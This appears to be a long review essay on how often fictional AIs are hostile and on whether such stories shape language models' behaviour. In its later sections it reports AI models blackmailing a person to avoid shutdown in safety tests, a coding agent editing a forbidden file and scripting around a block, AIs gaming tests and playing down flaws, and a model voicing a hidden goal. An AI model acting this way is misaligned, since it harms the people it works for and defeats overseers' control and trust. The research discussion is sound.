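| Fisher | Hand | 83 films | Film | No share; 55% have "mindless" machines | Almost no change in 35 years |
| Noessel, tone | Hand | Films and series up to 2017 | Title | No share; average slightly below neutral | Less negative since 1927 |
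| Noessel, characters | Hand | 327 characters, 1927–2018 | Character | About a third evil | None reported |
| Saffari and colleagues | Hand | 108 robots in 134 films | Robot | 10 of 59 servants disloyal (17%) | None reported |
| Oliveira and Yadollahi | Hand | 34 films and franchises | Robot | Slightly fewer violent robots than sociable ones | None reported |
| Turkish researcher | Hand | 11 most popular films, 2014–2024 | Film | Threat in 4 of 11 (36%) | More threat after 2020 |
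| Osawa and colleagues | Hand | 115 AIs, mostly from novels | One AI per work | At most about 36% unfriendly, if 0.5 is neutral | None reported |
| Freire-Sánchez and colleagues | Hand | 20 animated films | Film | Machines rebel in 7 of 20 (35%) | None reported |
| Stat Significant | Software | Over 24,000 film summaries | Film | About half villains | Steady for seventy years |
| Peiro and colleagues | Software | 113 film synopses | Passage | No share; 27% of classified text in "antagonist" group | None reported |
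| Recchia | Software | Over 100,000 film subtitles | Film dialogue | No share; control a recurring motif | None reported |
| Beentjes | Software | 39 books, 1950–2015 | Word or sentence | No share; 5 of 39 books more negative than positive | None by decade |

The figures that come closest to measuring the share of fictional machines that are hostile range from about a third to a half. None of the studies suggests that nearly all are hostile, though many of them covered well-known works and would have missed a large number of killer robots in forgotten ones. Stat Significant's sample should include many more obscure films, and its hostile share is still only about half.

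The half is a share of films and Noessel's third is a share of characters, so both may describe the same films. If 100 films had 150 machines in total, and 50 of the films had one hostile machine each, both figures would be right. The difference in categories could also explain the gap. Noessel put about a third of his characters in the middle, while a model that mostly labels machines friend or foe has to label many of those characters one or the other. If it split them evenly, his friendly and hostile thirds would each become a half.

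Prose fiction appears friendlier in both kinds of count, but Beentjes's word counts add very little to Osawa's ratings. The word counts measure the mood of sentences that are often not about machines, and several of the books appear in both samples.

The studies that followed films over time disagree more clearly. Stat Significant found no change over seventy years, Noessel's trend line rises, and AI becomes more threatening after 2020 in the films the Turkish researcher studied.

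The two series disagree partly because Stat Significant's covers only seventy years, back to about 1955, and so leaves out the two very dark German films at the beginning of Noessel's. From the 1950s on, Noessel's scores don't rise steadily either, but they are darker from 1960 to 1980, which should appear in Stat Significant's series as a higher villain share. That increase may be missing because less famous films didn't follow the same pattern, or because the classifier's mistakes flattened the series, especially in decades with few AI films.

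The Turkish researcher's result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because it covers a single decade and depends on four films. If films did turn darker after 2020, the change could also be too recent to stand out in a seventy-year series, and Noessel's scores can't show it because they end in 2017.

The number of hostile machines can also rise sharply while the share of AIs that are hostile stays the same. Suppose that 5% of films had an AI in some earlier decade and 15% do now, and that half of the AIs were villains both times. The share of films with an AI villain would have risen from 2.5% to 7.5%. Regular filmgoers would be right that they see three times as many evil machines, but they would also see three times as many friendly ones.

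## What is known about motives: cruelty, revenge, indifference and benevolence

Most counts of fictional machines separate good from evil, or friend from foe, and few record why a machine harms or helps people. Such a count would class AM, Dolores and the Terminator as hostile, though they harm people for different reasons. Nobody appears to have published a count of machines by motive, but two projects come close. Noessel listed the lessons about AI that films and series imply, and Hammele, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film* ("Artificial Intelligence in Film"), sorted about 70 films by their plots.

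Harm can have three kinds of motive. In sadistic harm, the machine's goal is to make people suffer. In retaliatory harm, it is punishing people for a wrong. In instrumental harm, it wants something else, and hurting people is a means to it or a side effect. A machine that kills people for their fuel would stop if it found another supply. A vengeful machine would keep killing even then, but it would not have started without the wrong. A sadistic machine would harm people even without a wrong to punish or a further goal.

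These motives only roughly match the cruel, vengeful and indifferent attitudes. Instrumental harm is broader than indifference, since it also includes cases where a machine hurts people to defend itself or because it thinks the harm will do them good.

### The lessons that films imply

Noessel's project began in autumn 2017 at a retreat in Norway, where eight people joined his workshop on AI stories. They wrote every screen AI they could think of on sticky notes and grouped the notes by theme. As he explains on Sci-fi interfaces, he then added titles from a Wikipedia list and IMDb, for a total of about 120 films, series and single episodes.

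For each title he asked what the story implies people should do about AI now. He called the answers "takeaways". If his list already had a takeaway that fitted, he tagged the title with it, and if not, he added a new one. A title could have several tags. He ended up with 35 takeaways, which he ranked by how often they occur. Eight of them bear fairly directly on what machines want for people:

| Takeaway | Rank out of 35 | Nearest attitude |
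|---|---|---|
| AI will be useful servants | 1 | Benevolent, or merely obedient |
| AI will seek to subjugate us | 3 | Unclear, since a ruler may despise people or mean well |
| AI will seek liberation | 6 | None, since wanting freedom need not involve ill will |
| AI will be evil | 7 | Hostile, with no motive given |
| AI will seek to eliminate humans | 14 | Hostile, with no motive given |
| Humans will be immaterial to AI | 15 | Indifferent |
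| AI will violently defend itself | 16 | None, though revenge can look the same |
| AI will learn to value life | 18 | Benevolent in the end |

Enslavement is therefore the most common harmful aim. The second most common takeaway overall is that evil people will use AI for evil, and in those stories the machine's attitude may not matter. No takeaway is about hatred, revenge or protecting people. The only takeaway about replacing people ranks 28th and concerns humans who use AI to replace someone they have lost.

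The ranking shows which lessons recur most, but it can't be used to work out what share of fictional machines has each motive. Noessel tagged stories rather than individual machines because the lesson depends on the whole story. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* has a single entry, although it contains the murderous Ultron and three helpful AIs. The tags also overlap, so a film about a machine that wants to wipe out humanity could count as both "eliminate" and "evil". On Sci-fi interfaces, he calls the method "much more of a craft than a science".

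The early titles may lack takeaways that Noessel added later, unless he went back over them. Macnamara warned about this problem. Noessel also weighted every title equally, though he pointed out that audiences have probably spent far more time with Data, who wants to be human, than with Ultron, who wants to destroy humanity.

He left out machines he considered mundane, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*, which detect whether a person means to walk through. In a reply to a reader, he said he had also excluded the calm ship's computer of the original series. Even though these choices removed some harmless machines, "useful servants" still came first.

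According to Sci-fi interfaces, machines that are evil from the start were especially common between 1965 and 1985. Noessel thinks that, apart from the *Terminator* series, filmmakers have largely stopped telling that story and now give an evil AI a reason. But in a post accompanying *Untold AI video* (2020), a recording of his talk on the project, he complains that AI villains often go wrong "for no reason or a silly reason", such as inherent evil or revenge. His examples include *I, Robot* and the *Matrix* films, all released after 1985, so the change may be less complete than he suggests.

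### Threat, liberation and relationship

Hammele asked how films about AI can be grouped by their central story and how the groups changed between 1970 and 2020. She chose Western feature films in which an AI acts as a character on Earth in a near future. Her own summary gives the number as 71, while Vrckovski (2026), reviewing the book in the German journal *MEDIENwissenschaft*, gives it as 70. The category figures reported by Kurpicz-Briki, in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, also add up to 70:

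| Story | Films | What happens | How the AI comes across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 29 (41%) | An AI endangers society (15 films) or individuals (14) | Evil |
| Liberation | 21 (30%) | An adult-like AI (11) or a childlike one (10) escapes people who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it | Good |
| Relationship | 20 (29%) | A human and an AI are lovers (13), parent and child (3) or friends (4) | Ambivalent |

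Hammele's share of threat films falls between the third of characters in Noessel's count and the half of films in Stat Significant's. It covers only near-future stories set on Earth, because the selection rule excludes *Star Wars* and other films set on distant planets.

The groups also give some idea of what the machines want. Hammele associates the threat films with a wish for control and power, the liberation films with a wish for freedom and equality, and the relationship films with a wish for company and unconditional love. In these last films, the human may have that wish as much as the machine does.

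A wish for control and power suggests that the AI harms people as a means to an end more than out of cruelty. Hammele's subdivisions of the threat films support this reading. Among films in which the AI threatens individuals, those of the 1970s deal with flight and torture in a confined space, those of the 1980s and 1990s with military killer robots, and those of the 2010s with manipulative, networked AIs. Films in which it threatens society deal with surveillance, nuclear war or a reactor disaster, and later secret control. Torture appears in only one of these six groups, and it can also be a means of getting information or obedience.

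Hammele grouped the films by plot, so the threat films can include machines with almost any motive. They include a computer that nearly starts a nuclear war by mistake and one that wants to rule the world. The relationship films include murderous lovers in the 1990s and an overanxious, domineering mother, so an AI can be attached to someone and still do harm. According to Kurpicz-Briki, the love affairs and parent-child relationships all eventually fail. In the friendships, the human first rejects the AI, then accepts it after they have carried out a mission together.

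Hammele also concludes that the AI in these films almost always stands for something else. She reads the liberation films of the 2010s, for example, as stories about the emancipation of women and oppressed minorities. An android that demands freedom in one of these films may have the motives of the people it represents, and so reveal little about how the filmmakers expect a real machine to feel about humans. She adds that filmmakers have increasingly mixed the three stories since 2010, which makes a single label per film less informative.

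### Survival, growth and ill-treatment

Saffari and colleagues, who counted loyal and disloyal robot servants, argue that fictional robots with enough intelligence see themselves as living beings and want to survive and evolve. The wish to survive makes them afraid, and the wish to evolve makes them greedy. Either can lead to war if a robot decides that people stand in its way. Their examples are HAL in *2001*, who kills to survive, and *I, Robot*, where the motive is evolution.

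Their other explanation is that people mistreat robots. People in these films feel superior to the robots they have made, often pity or fear them, and sometimes abuse them. Self-aware robots respond by conspiring, rebelling or going to open war, as in *Westworld*. Like Hammele, Saffari and colleagues think screenwriters use such robots to explore human problems, including racism and class divisions. They give examples of each cause of conflict but don't say how many robots it applies to.

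Assigning one cause to each robot would also be difficult. A coder could classify HAL's murders as self-defence, indifference or madness. Saffari and colleagues read them as self-preservation. Noessel emphasises that HAL kills to protect the mission without considering human welfare. Fisher, the Edinburgh computer scientist, thinks conflicting instructions drive HAL insane. The film supports all three readings. HAL acts after lip-reading the astronauts' plan to disconnect him, and tells one of them that the mission is too important to put at risk.

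### Twelve machines recoded

Fisher's public table of AI films covers several hundred titles and includes his own description of each machine's attitude. He calls the machines "helpful" in more than sixty films, "malevolent" in more than twenty, "vengeful" or "vindictive" in three, and "sadistic" in one. Sequels inflate the larger figures, and he describes many killers in other ways, such as "kill, kill, kill", so these are not counts of attitudes. They do show that his descriptions seldom include a motive. A "malevolent" machine wishes people harm, but the word does not specify whether it enjoys the harm or wants revenge.

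The next table classifies twelve of his entries under the four attitudes, based on his wording or, where that is not enough, on the plot. A question mark means another label would be defensible.

| Film | Fisher's description | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maximum Surge* (2003) | "wants world domination, sadistic, immature" | Cruel | A sadist enjoys other people's pain |
| *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) | "angry, vengeful" | Vengeful | A phone assistant turns on humanity after its maker discards it |
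| *Aero-Troopers* (2003) | Uses people to survive, "killing them as a side effect" | Indifferent | People are only a resource |
| *Big Hero 6* (2014) | "helpful, caring" | Benevolent | A robot nurse looks after people |
| *The Iron Giant* (1999) | "sympathetic, self-sacrificing" | Benevolent | The robot flies into a missile to save a town |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | "malevolent" | Indifferent? | The android kills without pleasure or a grudge, but Fisher's word implies ill will |
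| *Ex Machina* (2014) | "friendly, manipulative" | Indifferent? | Ava uses a man to escape and leaves him locked in, but killing her maker could be revenge |
| *Her* (2013) | "like human, but superpowered" | Benevolent? | Samantha loves her user, then leaves him |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | "tragic, malevolent" | Unclear | HAL could be defending himself, the mission or neither |
| *Westworld* (1973) | "malevolent" | Unclear | Theme-park androids start killing guests, and nobody finds out why |
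| *Appleseed: Ex Machina* (2007) | "controlling, manipulative" | Mixed | The AI enslaves people to bring them peace |
| *M3GAN* (2022) | A "protective attitude that goes extreme" | Mixed | A robot doll protects one child by killing others |

This table illustrates how coding works. It deliberately mixes easy entries with hard ones, so its five plain labels and seven doubtful ones don't show how often films in general are easy or hard to code. There was only one coder, so there is no kappa to measure agreement between coders.

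The recoding shows how much the labels depend on what the coder reads. From Fisher's words alone, the Terminator and the androids of the 1973 *Westworld* would probably end up in the same category as a torturer. With knowledge of the plots, the Terminator becomes "indifferent" and the androids get no label. Fisher rates the androids' minds as "low", which in his scheme means that they react without any intentions of their own. For *Revolt* (2017), he writes "no attitude" in the column. A coding scheme for motives therefore needs one label for machines without motives and another for motives the story never explains. Otherwise coders will have to guess, and their guesses will be counted as findings.

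### Where the categories blur

A revolt can be revenge for a past wrong or self-defence against a present danger. In many stories the robots have suffered abuse and are still in danger, so the same attack serves both purposes. Cave and Dihal's "uprising" covers both, and Noessel has a takeaway for violent self-defence but none for revenge. To tell the two apart, coders could look at what the machine does once it is safe. A robot that escapes and leaves its former owners alone was probably defending itself, while one that goes back to attack them wants revenge. The test fails if the film ends before the machine is safe, or if the machine believes it will never be safe while people exist.

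Some artificial rulers harm people for the people's own good, which makes them neither cruel nor simply benevolent. The computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* takes control of the world's nuclear weapons, kills people who resist, and promises an end to war. VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*, uses robots to impose a curfew because it has concluded that people must be protected from themselves. Saffari and colleagues attribute that film's conflict to the robots' evolution, but VIKI's own explanation sounds more like that of a misguided guardian.

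A machine that rules people to protect them is benevolent if coders go by its goal and hostile if they go by its methods. Recording goals and methods separately would distinguish this kind of ruler from one that only wants power. Coders would still have to decide whether to believe the machine, since a ruler that only wants power may also claim to be protecting people.

An AI that leaves humans may be indifferent to them or fond of them. In *Her*, the operating system Samantha outgrows human company and leaves with the other AIs, but she tells her user that she loves him. A coder who labels the final state, as Noessel did, might call this indifference because she has gone, or benevolence because she leaves with affection. In other stories, an AI leaves because people no longer interest it, and a plot summary may describe both kinds of departure in the same words.

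A machine can also have different attitudes toward different people. M3GAN kills a child's enemies because she is devoted to the child. "Mixed" is accurate, but it puts her in the same category as Appleseed's enslaver, who treats everybody alike. Recording the attitude toward each important human character would avoid this, but it would give coders many more judgements to disagree about.

### Why machines help people

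Researchers know as little about the motives of friendly machines. Noessel's most frequent takeaway is "useful servants," but a servant may care about its owner or merely follow orders. In his post on AI villains, he observes that films rarely explain why a good AI is good, beyond suggesting that its makers programmed it that way.

Saffari and colleagues give a few reasons for loyalty. Some robot servants are loyal because their intelligence is too limited for anything else. The care robot in *Robot & Frank* is loyal out of conscientiousness, and the Iron Giant becomes loyal after making friends with people. Only the care robot and the Iron Giant could clearly count as benevolent.

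Noessel's category "AI will learn to value life" covers machines that start out evil or neutral and come to love people, such as the police robot in *Chappie*. He dislikes the idea because it suggests that nobody needs to design a machine with good goals. The 2010s films Hammele studied include childlike AIs willing to sacrifice themselves for their human families. In these stories, benevolence develops through attachment to particular people, so it may not extend to strangers.

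### Cruelty and instrumental harm compared

Cruelty for its own sake seems to be less common on screen than harm done as a means to something else. Power, survival and freedom are the recurring aims in these studies, and a machine can hurt people in pursuit of any of these without wanting anyone to suffer. Fisher's single "sadistic" machine also wants to dominate the world.

The evidence on cruelty is weak because no coding scheme had a category for it. Sadistic machines may be among those that Noessel tagged as "evil", a takeaway that ranks well above "humans will be immaterial to AI", but his examples suggest that many of these machines have other goals. In *Tron*, the Master Control Program wants power. In *Demon Seed*, a computer imprisons and impregnates a woman because it wants a child with a body. She suffers terribly, and the film could be called cruel, but her suffering isn't the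 computer's goal.

Noessel's character ratings set only a loose upper limit on how many machines are cruel or vengeful. If about a third of his 327 screen machines are evil, the cruel share could be anywhere from almost none to about a third, and so could the vengeful share. The two shares can add up to more than a third only if some machines are both.

Revenge is harder to classify than cruelty. Noessel treats it as a familiar motive, as do Saffari and colleagues, but in the liberation films it is hard to separate from the wish for freedom. A study that labelled every rebel as vengeful would find far more revenge than one that counted only machines that punish someone.

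There is even less evidence for novels, comics and games. Osawa and colleagues rated how friendly each AI is to humans, so a machine that tortures people for pleasure and one that kills them because they are in its way could both score 0. Ellison's AM, the clearest sadist among well-known machines, comes from a short story, and nobody has counted similar machines in prose fiction.

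## From a count of stories to a model's expectations

Counts of fictional machines interest people who build language models because a model that developers set up to talk to people as an AI may draw on the AIs in its pretraining text. If many of those AIs are hostile, the model may come to treat hostility as normal for an AI and act that way.

Everyone agrees on how pretraining works and that the training text includes stories about machines. People disagree about how much those stories matter relative to the rest of the text, whether a chatbot gets its character from them, and whether later training overrides them. Counts of hostile machines help answer only the first question, and only after converting them into word counts, because researchers counted works and characters while a model learns from words.

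### Works and words

A count of films gives each one equal weight, but a model generally learns more from films that have more text about them. A forgotten film may have only a short summary online. *The Terminator* has a script and subtitles, as well as reviews, fan fiction, wiki pages and news articles that mention it. If the script had 20,000 words and people had written 20 million words about the film, the script would be about 0.1% of the text.

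Fiction also seems to be a small part of the web. About 5% of the longer web pages sampled for *IdeaLens* (2026), a project on detecting AI-generated ideas, are creative writing. News articles, blogs and reviews are each more common. The sample doesn't include collections of books, so it is only a rough guide to what a model learns from.

Writing about a fictional machine can differ in tone from the story itself. Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019), in *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, searched a large digital library of computing papers for 18 popular science fiction robots, taken from the Robot Hall of Fame and a list compiled by IMDb users. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017. Most of the mentions were neutral or utopian, and the team concluded that computing researchers make little use of the dystopian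 side of science fiction.

This picture is much milder than Stat Significant's, in which about half of AI characters in films are villains. The choice of robots may explain part of the difference, since a list of favourites probably leans toward lovable ones. Computing researchers also have reasons to be optimistic about technology, and newspaper columnists might write about the same robots quite differently.

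*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a study of papers on how people interact with computers, gives examples of how little a paper may include of a story it mentions. One paper says that the driverless car KITT, from an American television series, "is no longer science fiction". Another says that HAL's disobedience led to the deaths of his crewmates, but omits the contradictory orders that made him disobey.

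A mention of a story can also change which side the reader takes. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) finds the phrase "science fiction" in 101 (37.4%) of the academic works it covers on whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration. It quotes the scholar Seo-Young Chu on *R.U.R.*, in which a Humanity League protests against the robots' exploitation before they revolt. Someone classifying the play would have to label Čapek's robots hostile, but this literature presents them as victims of injustice.

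To convert counts of stories into an estimate for a model's text, researchers would need two numbers for each kind of source. One is n, the amount of text about AI, and the other is h, the share of that text in which the AI is hostile. The overall hostile share is then:

overall share = sum of (n × h) / sum of n

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Source | Amount of text about AI (n) | Hostile share (h) | Hostile text (n × h) |
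|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Ordinary technical and chat text | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Commentary on AI risk | 15 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 9.3% | 9.3 |

In this example, half of the machines in the stories are hostile, but only 9.3% of the text about AI shows a hostile machine. If a third of the fictional machines were hostile, as in Noessel's count of characters, the overall share would fall only to about 8.5%. If there were twice as much risk commentary, the overall share would rise to about 13.3%. Measuring the amount of risk commentary would therefore be more useful here than settling whether a third or a half of fictional machines are hostile.

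A real calculation would need separate rows for reviews, wikis and fan fiction, and h is hard to define for them. An enthusiastic review of *The Terminator*, for example, still describes an android that kills people. The amount of each kind of text is also uncertain, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training and may include some sources more than once.

### The average and the situation

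The overall share would be a model's expectation only if the model had no other information. But a model always has some text to work from, and it predicts what usually follows text of that kind. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, the closest material is technical and chat text, where the hostile share in the example is 1%. If the text reads like a story, the closest material is fiction, where the share is 50%.

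Many situations resemble several sources at once. For example, a company might tell its AI system that the system is about to be replaced. Suppose a fifth of the AI text in fiction and in risk commentary is about AIs facing shutdown, but only a thousandth of the ordinary AI text is. The formula still works if n is the amount of text about shutdown, which is 1 unit for fiction, 3 for risk commentary and 0.08 for ordinary text. If the hostile share of each source stays the same, the result is about 42%. Ordinary text makes up four-fifths of the AI text in this example, but it barely affects the result.

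A model trained on such a mixture could be harmless in nearly every conversation and still produce a hostile AI in a scene about shutdown. The researcher Owain Evans found a similar pattern when he trained a model on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. According to Qureshi's podcast summary of the work, the model usually behaved normally but misbehaved whenever a prompt mentioned the sea.

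Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, thinks context had this kind of effect in its own safety tests. In one test, a model handling an organisation's email learns that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Some models, including versions of Claude, responded with blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and didn't prepare the model to act on its own. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do. This fits their finding that the model misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude.

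Kutasov and colleagues say that the model most likely learned these expectations from science fiction. As evidence, they report that training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail. This shows that stories can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't establish that older stories caused the original behaviour. The new ones could equally have counteracted expectations from news, risk commentary or accounts of human blackmailers.

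Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", according to Euronews (2026), which described that text as fictional stories. But internet text also includes risk commentary, which accounts for more than twice as much hostile text as fiction in the example above.

Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, accepts Anthropic's explanation and adds that most of our common myths about AI are bad news. The film counts don't support "most", since even the highest estimate puts villains at about half of the AIs. But people write a lot about Finn's examples, which include *The Terminator*, *2001* and *The Matrix*. Most of the text about fictional AIs could therefore be about hostile ones, even if they are a minority of the characters.

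### Characters a model can play

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), also at Anthropic, explain why a chatbot might take its behaviour from characters. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to work out what the people in it want and believe. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many different characters, which they call personas. Post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. On this view, the model is like an author and the Assistant is like a character in the author's story.

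Early in post-training, the model learns that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues expect it to draw on the AIs in its pretraining text, and they regret that many fictional AIs, such as the Terminator and HAL, are "bad role models". In one example, they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Writers on AI risk have long used a paperclip-making machine as an example of an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of a trivial aim. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would have encouraged this goal, so they conclude that the model was imitating a stock character.

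The example is good evidence that Claude borrowed an existing character, but it is weak evidence of how hostile Claude is by default, because the researchers had already written that the AI had something to hide. The paperclip maker is indifferent to people rather than cruel, and it is better known from essays and thought experiments than from films, so a count of film robots alone would have missed it.

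A model can draw on many characters besides fictional machines. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors", as if it were human. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If a chatbot draws this heavily on human characters, the way people treat one another in its training text may matter more than the way robots treat people. Marks and colleagues also think that text about earlier chatbots influences later ones, and the amount of it is growing.

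A likeable machine is also not always a good model for a chatbot. The AIs in Hammele's liberation films come across as good, but they are on the run from people who want to control or destroy them. A count that sorts machines into hostile and friendly would label them friendly, yet developers would like a chatbot to accept shutdown and retraining. Marks and colleagues observe that fictional characters are rarely comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, and they suggest writing new stories that include these traits.

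Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The model may have no goals of its own and simply simulate the character, in which case the stories it learned from could be very informative. Or it may have its own goals and play the Assistant as an actor plays a part. It could then resemble a kind robot from a children's film while pursuing a goal no writer had imagined. Programs can acquire goals without stories, since some have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training would give language models more opportunity to acquire goals this way, though they saw no sign during 2025 that their account was becoming less useful.

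### The self-fulfilling argument

The year before, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had raised a closely related worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He argued that predictions of bad AI behaviour could help bring it about. For example, a powerful model trained to predict a blog post saying that powerful models will probably have bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals.

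Turner's example is commentary, not fiction. A model may be more likely to connect commentary with itself, because an essay about the dangers of language models describes the kind of system it is, unlike a novel about a murderous android. An expert consulted by the AI Futures Project thought the risk was greater still for research papers that discuss a specific model by name, because a later model might identify with the named one.

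In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He points out that AI systems often misbehave in ways that people had already described online, and offers three possible reasons. The writers may have predicted correctly, researchers may look only for the behaviour they expect, or the writing may have caused the behaviour. A chatbot's resemblance to a story fits all three, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

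Turner had cited an analysis that traced which training passages most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. The top passage was about HAL. Bronson Schoen, a reader of Turner's post, pointed out that the second was about a man dying of thirst who comes face to face with a snake, and took this as a sign that a model can learn about self-preservation without fictional AIs. That seems right, and stories about people and animals struggling to survive must far outnumber those about computers. But his point leaves open whether stories like HAL's teach a model that an AI, in particular, would want to survive.

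Another reader, Raemon, expected a sufficiently capable AI to work out deception for itself, even if its training text left it out. Turner replied that he didn't want to keep models ignorant. A model can know that an AI might deceive people without repeated practice at predicting that AIs do. Raemon also wanted to use capable AIs to help make even more capable ones safe, which is hard if they know nothing about what can go wrong.

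Turner wants developers to change the training data. They could filter out text about villainous AI, label it so that the model learns to keep it separate, or add more text about AIs that behave well. He doesn't ask people to stop writing about the dangers of AI, and he doubts that stopping would make a difference among the trillions of words and word fragments in a training set. Removing fiction altogether would have a drawback, because training on novels helps a model keep track of who is who in a text, as the experiments in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) show.

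### Whether knowing the difference helps

Some sceptics doubt that stories do much harm, because models can distinguish fiction from fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that one model separated real things from well-known fictional ones almost perfectly. If a model can identify HAL as a film character, it seems to have no more reason to copy him than a person does.

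The worry is about what a model writes when it speaks as an AI, and that doesn't depend on the model believing that HAL exists. A novelist who knows her murderer is invented still has to write the murder. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing each text appropriately, which for a thriller means writing more of the thriller. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues wrote were plainly fictional, yet they changed the model's behaviour.

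The ability to recognise fiction probably helps most in everyday use, where a request for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula doesn't suggest a story. It offers less protection in a test about an AI facing shutdown, which is invented but presented as real. The researchers who tested the model asked it directly whether each thing was real or fictional, and a model could answer such questions perfectly without applying the distinction to its own situation.

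### Goals learned from tasks

Other sceptics accept that stories have some influence but think later training matters much more. Critics told the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, that its own story of an AI takeover might teach AIs to attempt one. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replied that post-training outweighs pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a film robot, and even seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, which few fictional robots have.

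They expect the more serious dangers to come from training on tasks. Developers reward models for solving many problems in mathematics, programming and computer use, and a model trained this way may come to value success above the rules people set. Their example is a programming agent on the platform Replit. Its users told it not to edit a certain file, but it did so because that was the easiest way to solve its problem. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the change for it.

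The group also expected this kind of training to grow from 1–10% of the computing work to half by 2026. They find it plausible that a larger share of the computing produces a larger share of a model's values, but they know of no formal argument for this. If they are right, a count of fictional machines would become less useful for predicting a chatbot's behavior.

The AI Futures Project's best-known point is that a single new story is "a drop in the ocean" beside thousands of stories about good and bad AIs and millions about good and bad people. This is a fair reply to critics who want one group of writers to stop, but it doesn't answer Turner, who is concerned with what all of the text together teaches a model. The project accepts that in that case developers should clean up the data, and adds that they could use the same effect for good by giving models a million stories about AIs that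 cooperate with people.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, likewise connects much of today's misbehaviour with training. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that try to score well by writing programs that pass a particular test without solving the problem, or by playing down flaws in their work. The fictional machines in the film studies mostly want power, survival or freedom, and hardly any cheat on a test. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their stories to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

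A reader of the AI Futures Project's article objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations unlike anything in its post-training. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail in the same way. Both sides could therefore be right about different behaviour, if task training causes the cheating and stories cause some of the melodrama. In that case, stories would matter less as post-training covered more situations, and would remain important mainly in unfamiliar ones.

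A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article suggested that fictional AIs resist shutdown for the same reason a real one might, which is that a machine can't achieve its goals once it has been switched off. On this view, a real AI could resist shutdown without imitating fiction or being trained with faulty rewards, and cleaning up the training text would change little, since any sufficiently intelligent machine with a goal would reach the same conclusion.

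These explanations lead to different predictions. If a model is imitating characters, its behaviour should change with the AI's name, how much the situation resembles a story, and the stories in its training text. If it learned from its tasks to pursue success, it should also misbehave in ordinary work that doesn't resemble fiction, and adding kinder stories to its training text should make little difference there. If it resists shutdown because it has reasoned that shutdown would defeat its goal, the resistance should weaken when the goal no longer depends on the model staying on.

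## Experiments on what models write and learn about AI characters

In some experiments, researchers ask a language model to write about an artificial being and compare the result with stories by people. In others, they train several versions of a model on different text about AI and check whether the versions behave differently. In the most direct comparison of stories, the models' artificial beings seem kinder than the ones people wrote. The training experiments show that text about AI can change how a model answers questions about AI, but the effect shrinks or disappears in more realistic tests.

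### The same story by people and by chatbots

Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, asked people and language models to continue the same short story opening, which had two versions. In one, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it, and in the other, a different human falls in love with it.

In June 2019, 250 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each wrote a story. Chatbots could not yet have written the stories for them. In March 2023, Beguš collected 80 stories from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in May 2024 another 50 from Llama 3, an open model from Meta. She compared the stories' themes, their characters' gender and race, and their storytelling quality. She did not label what the artificial humans want for people, so readers have to infer that from her account of the themes.

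Only the human writers made violence a theme, both toward humans and toward artificial humans. One imagined a war with robots as a new species, and in two of the stories the creation takes its maker's place. The machine isn't always the source of the violence. In one story, an inventor sells his android as a wife, has the husband killed, takes the android back and moves to Bermuda. The writer meant it as a warning about evil creators.

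Beguš calls the GPT stories "overwhelmingly techno-positive". Most treat love between a human and a machine as a sign of social progress, and few of the romances fail. In one GPT-4 story, the artificial woman helps to defeat the villain, a man who threatens to expose the inventor because his organisation wants an army of obedient androids. Llama 3's stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's.

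The GPT models wrote kind machines even though they knew of hostile ones. When Beguš gave them short passages with a character's name hidden and asked them to fill it in, they recognised every film and series script she tried, including *The Terminator* and *2001*. The human writers probably knew those films too, but when she asked what had influenced them, ten named *Her*, eight named *Ex Machina* and only one named *The Terminator*. Both the models and the human writers were continuing an opening about falling in love, which calls for a romance.

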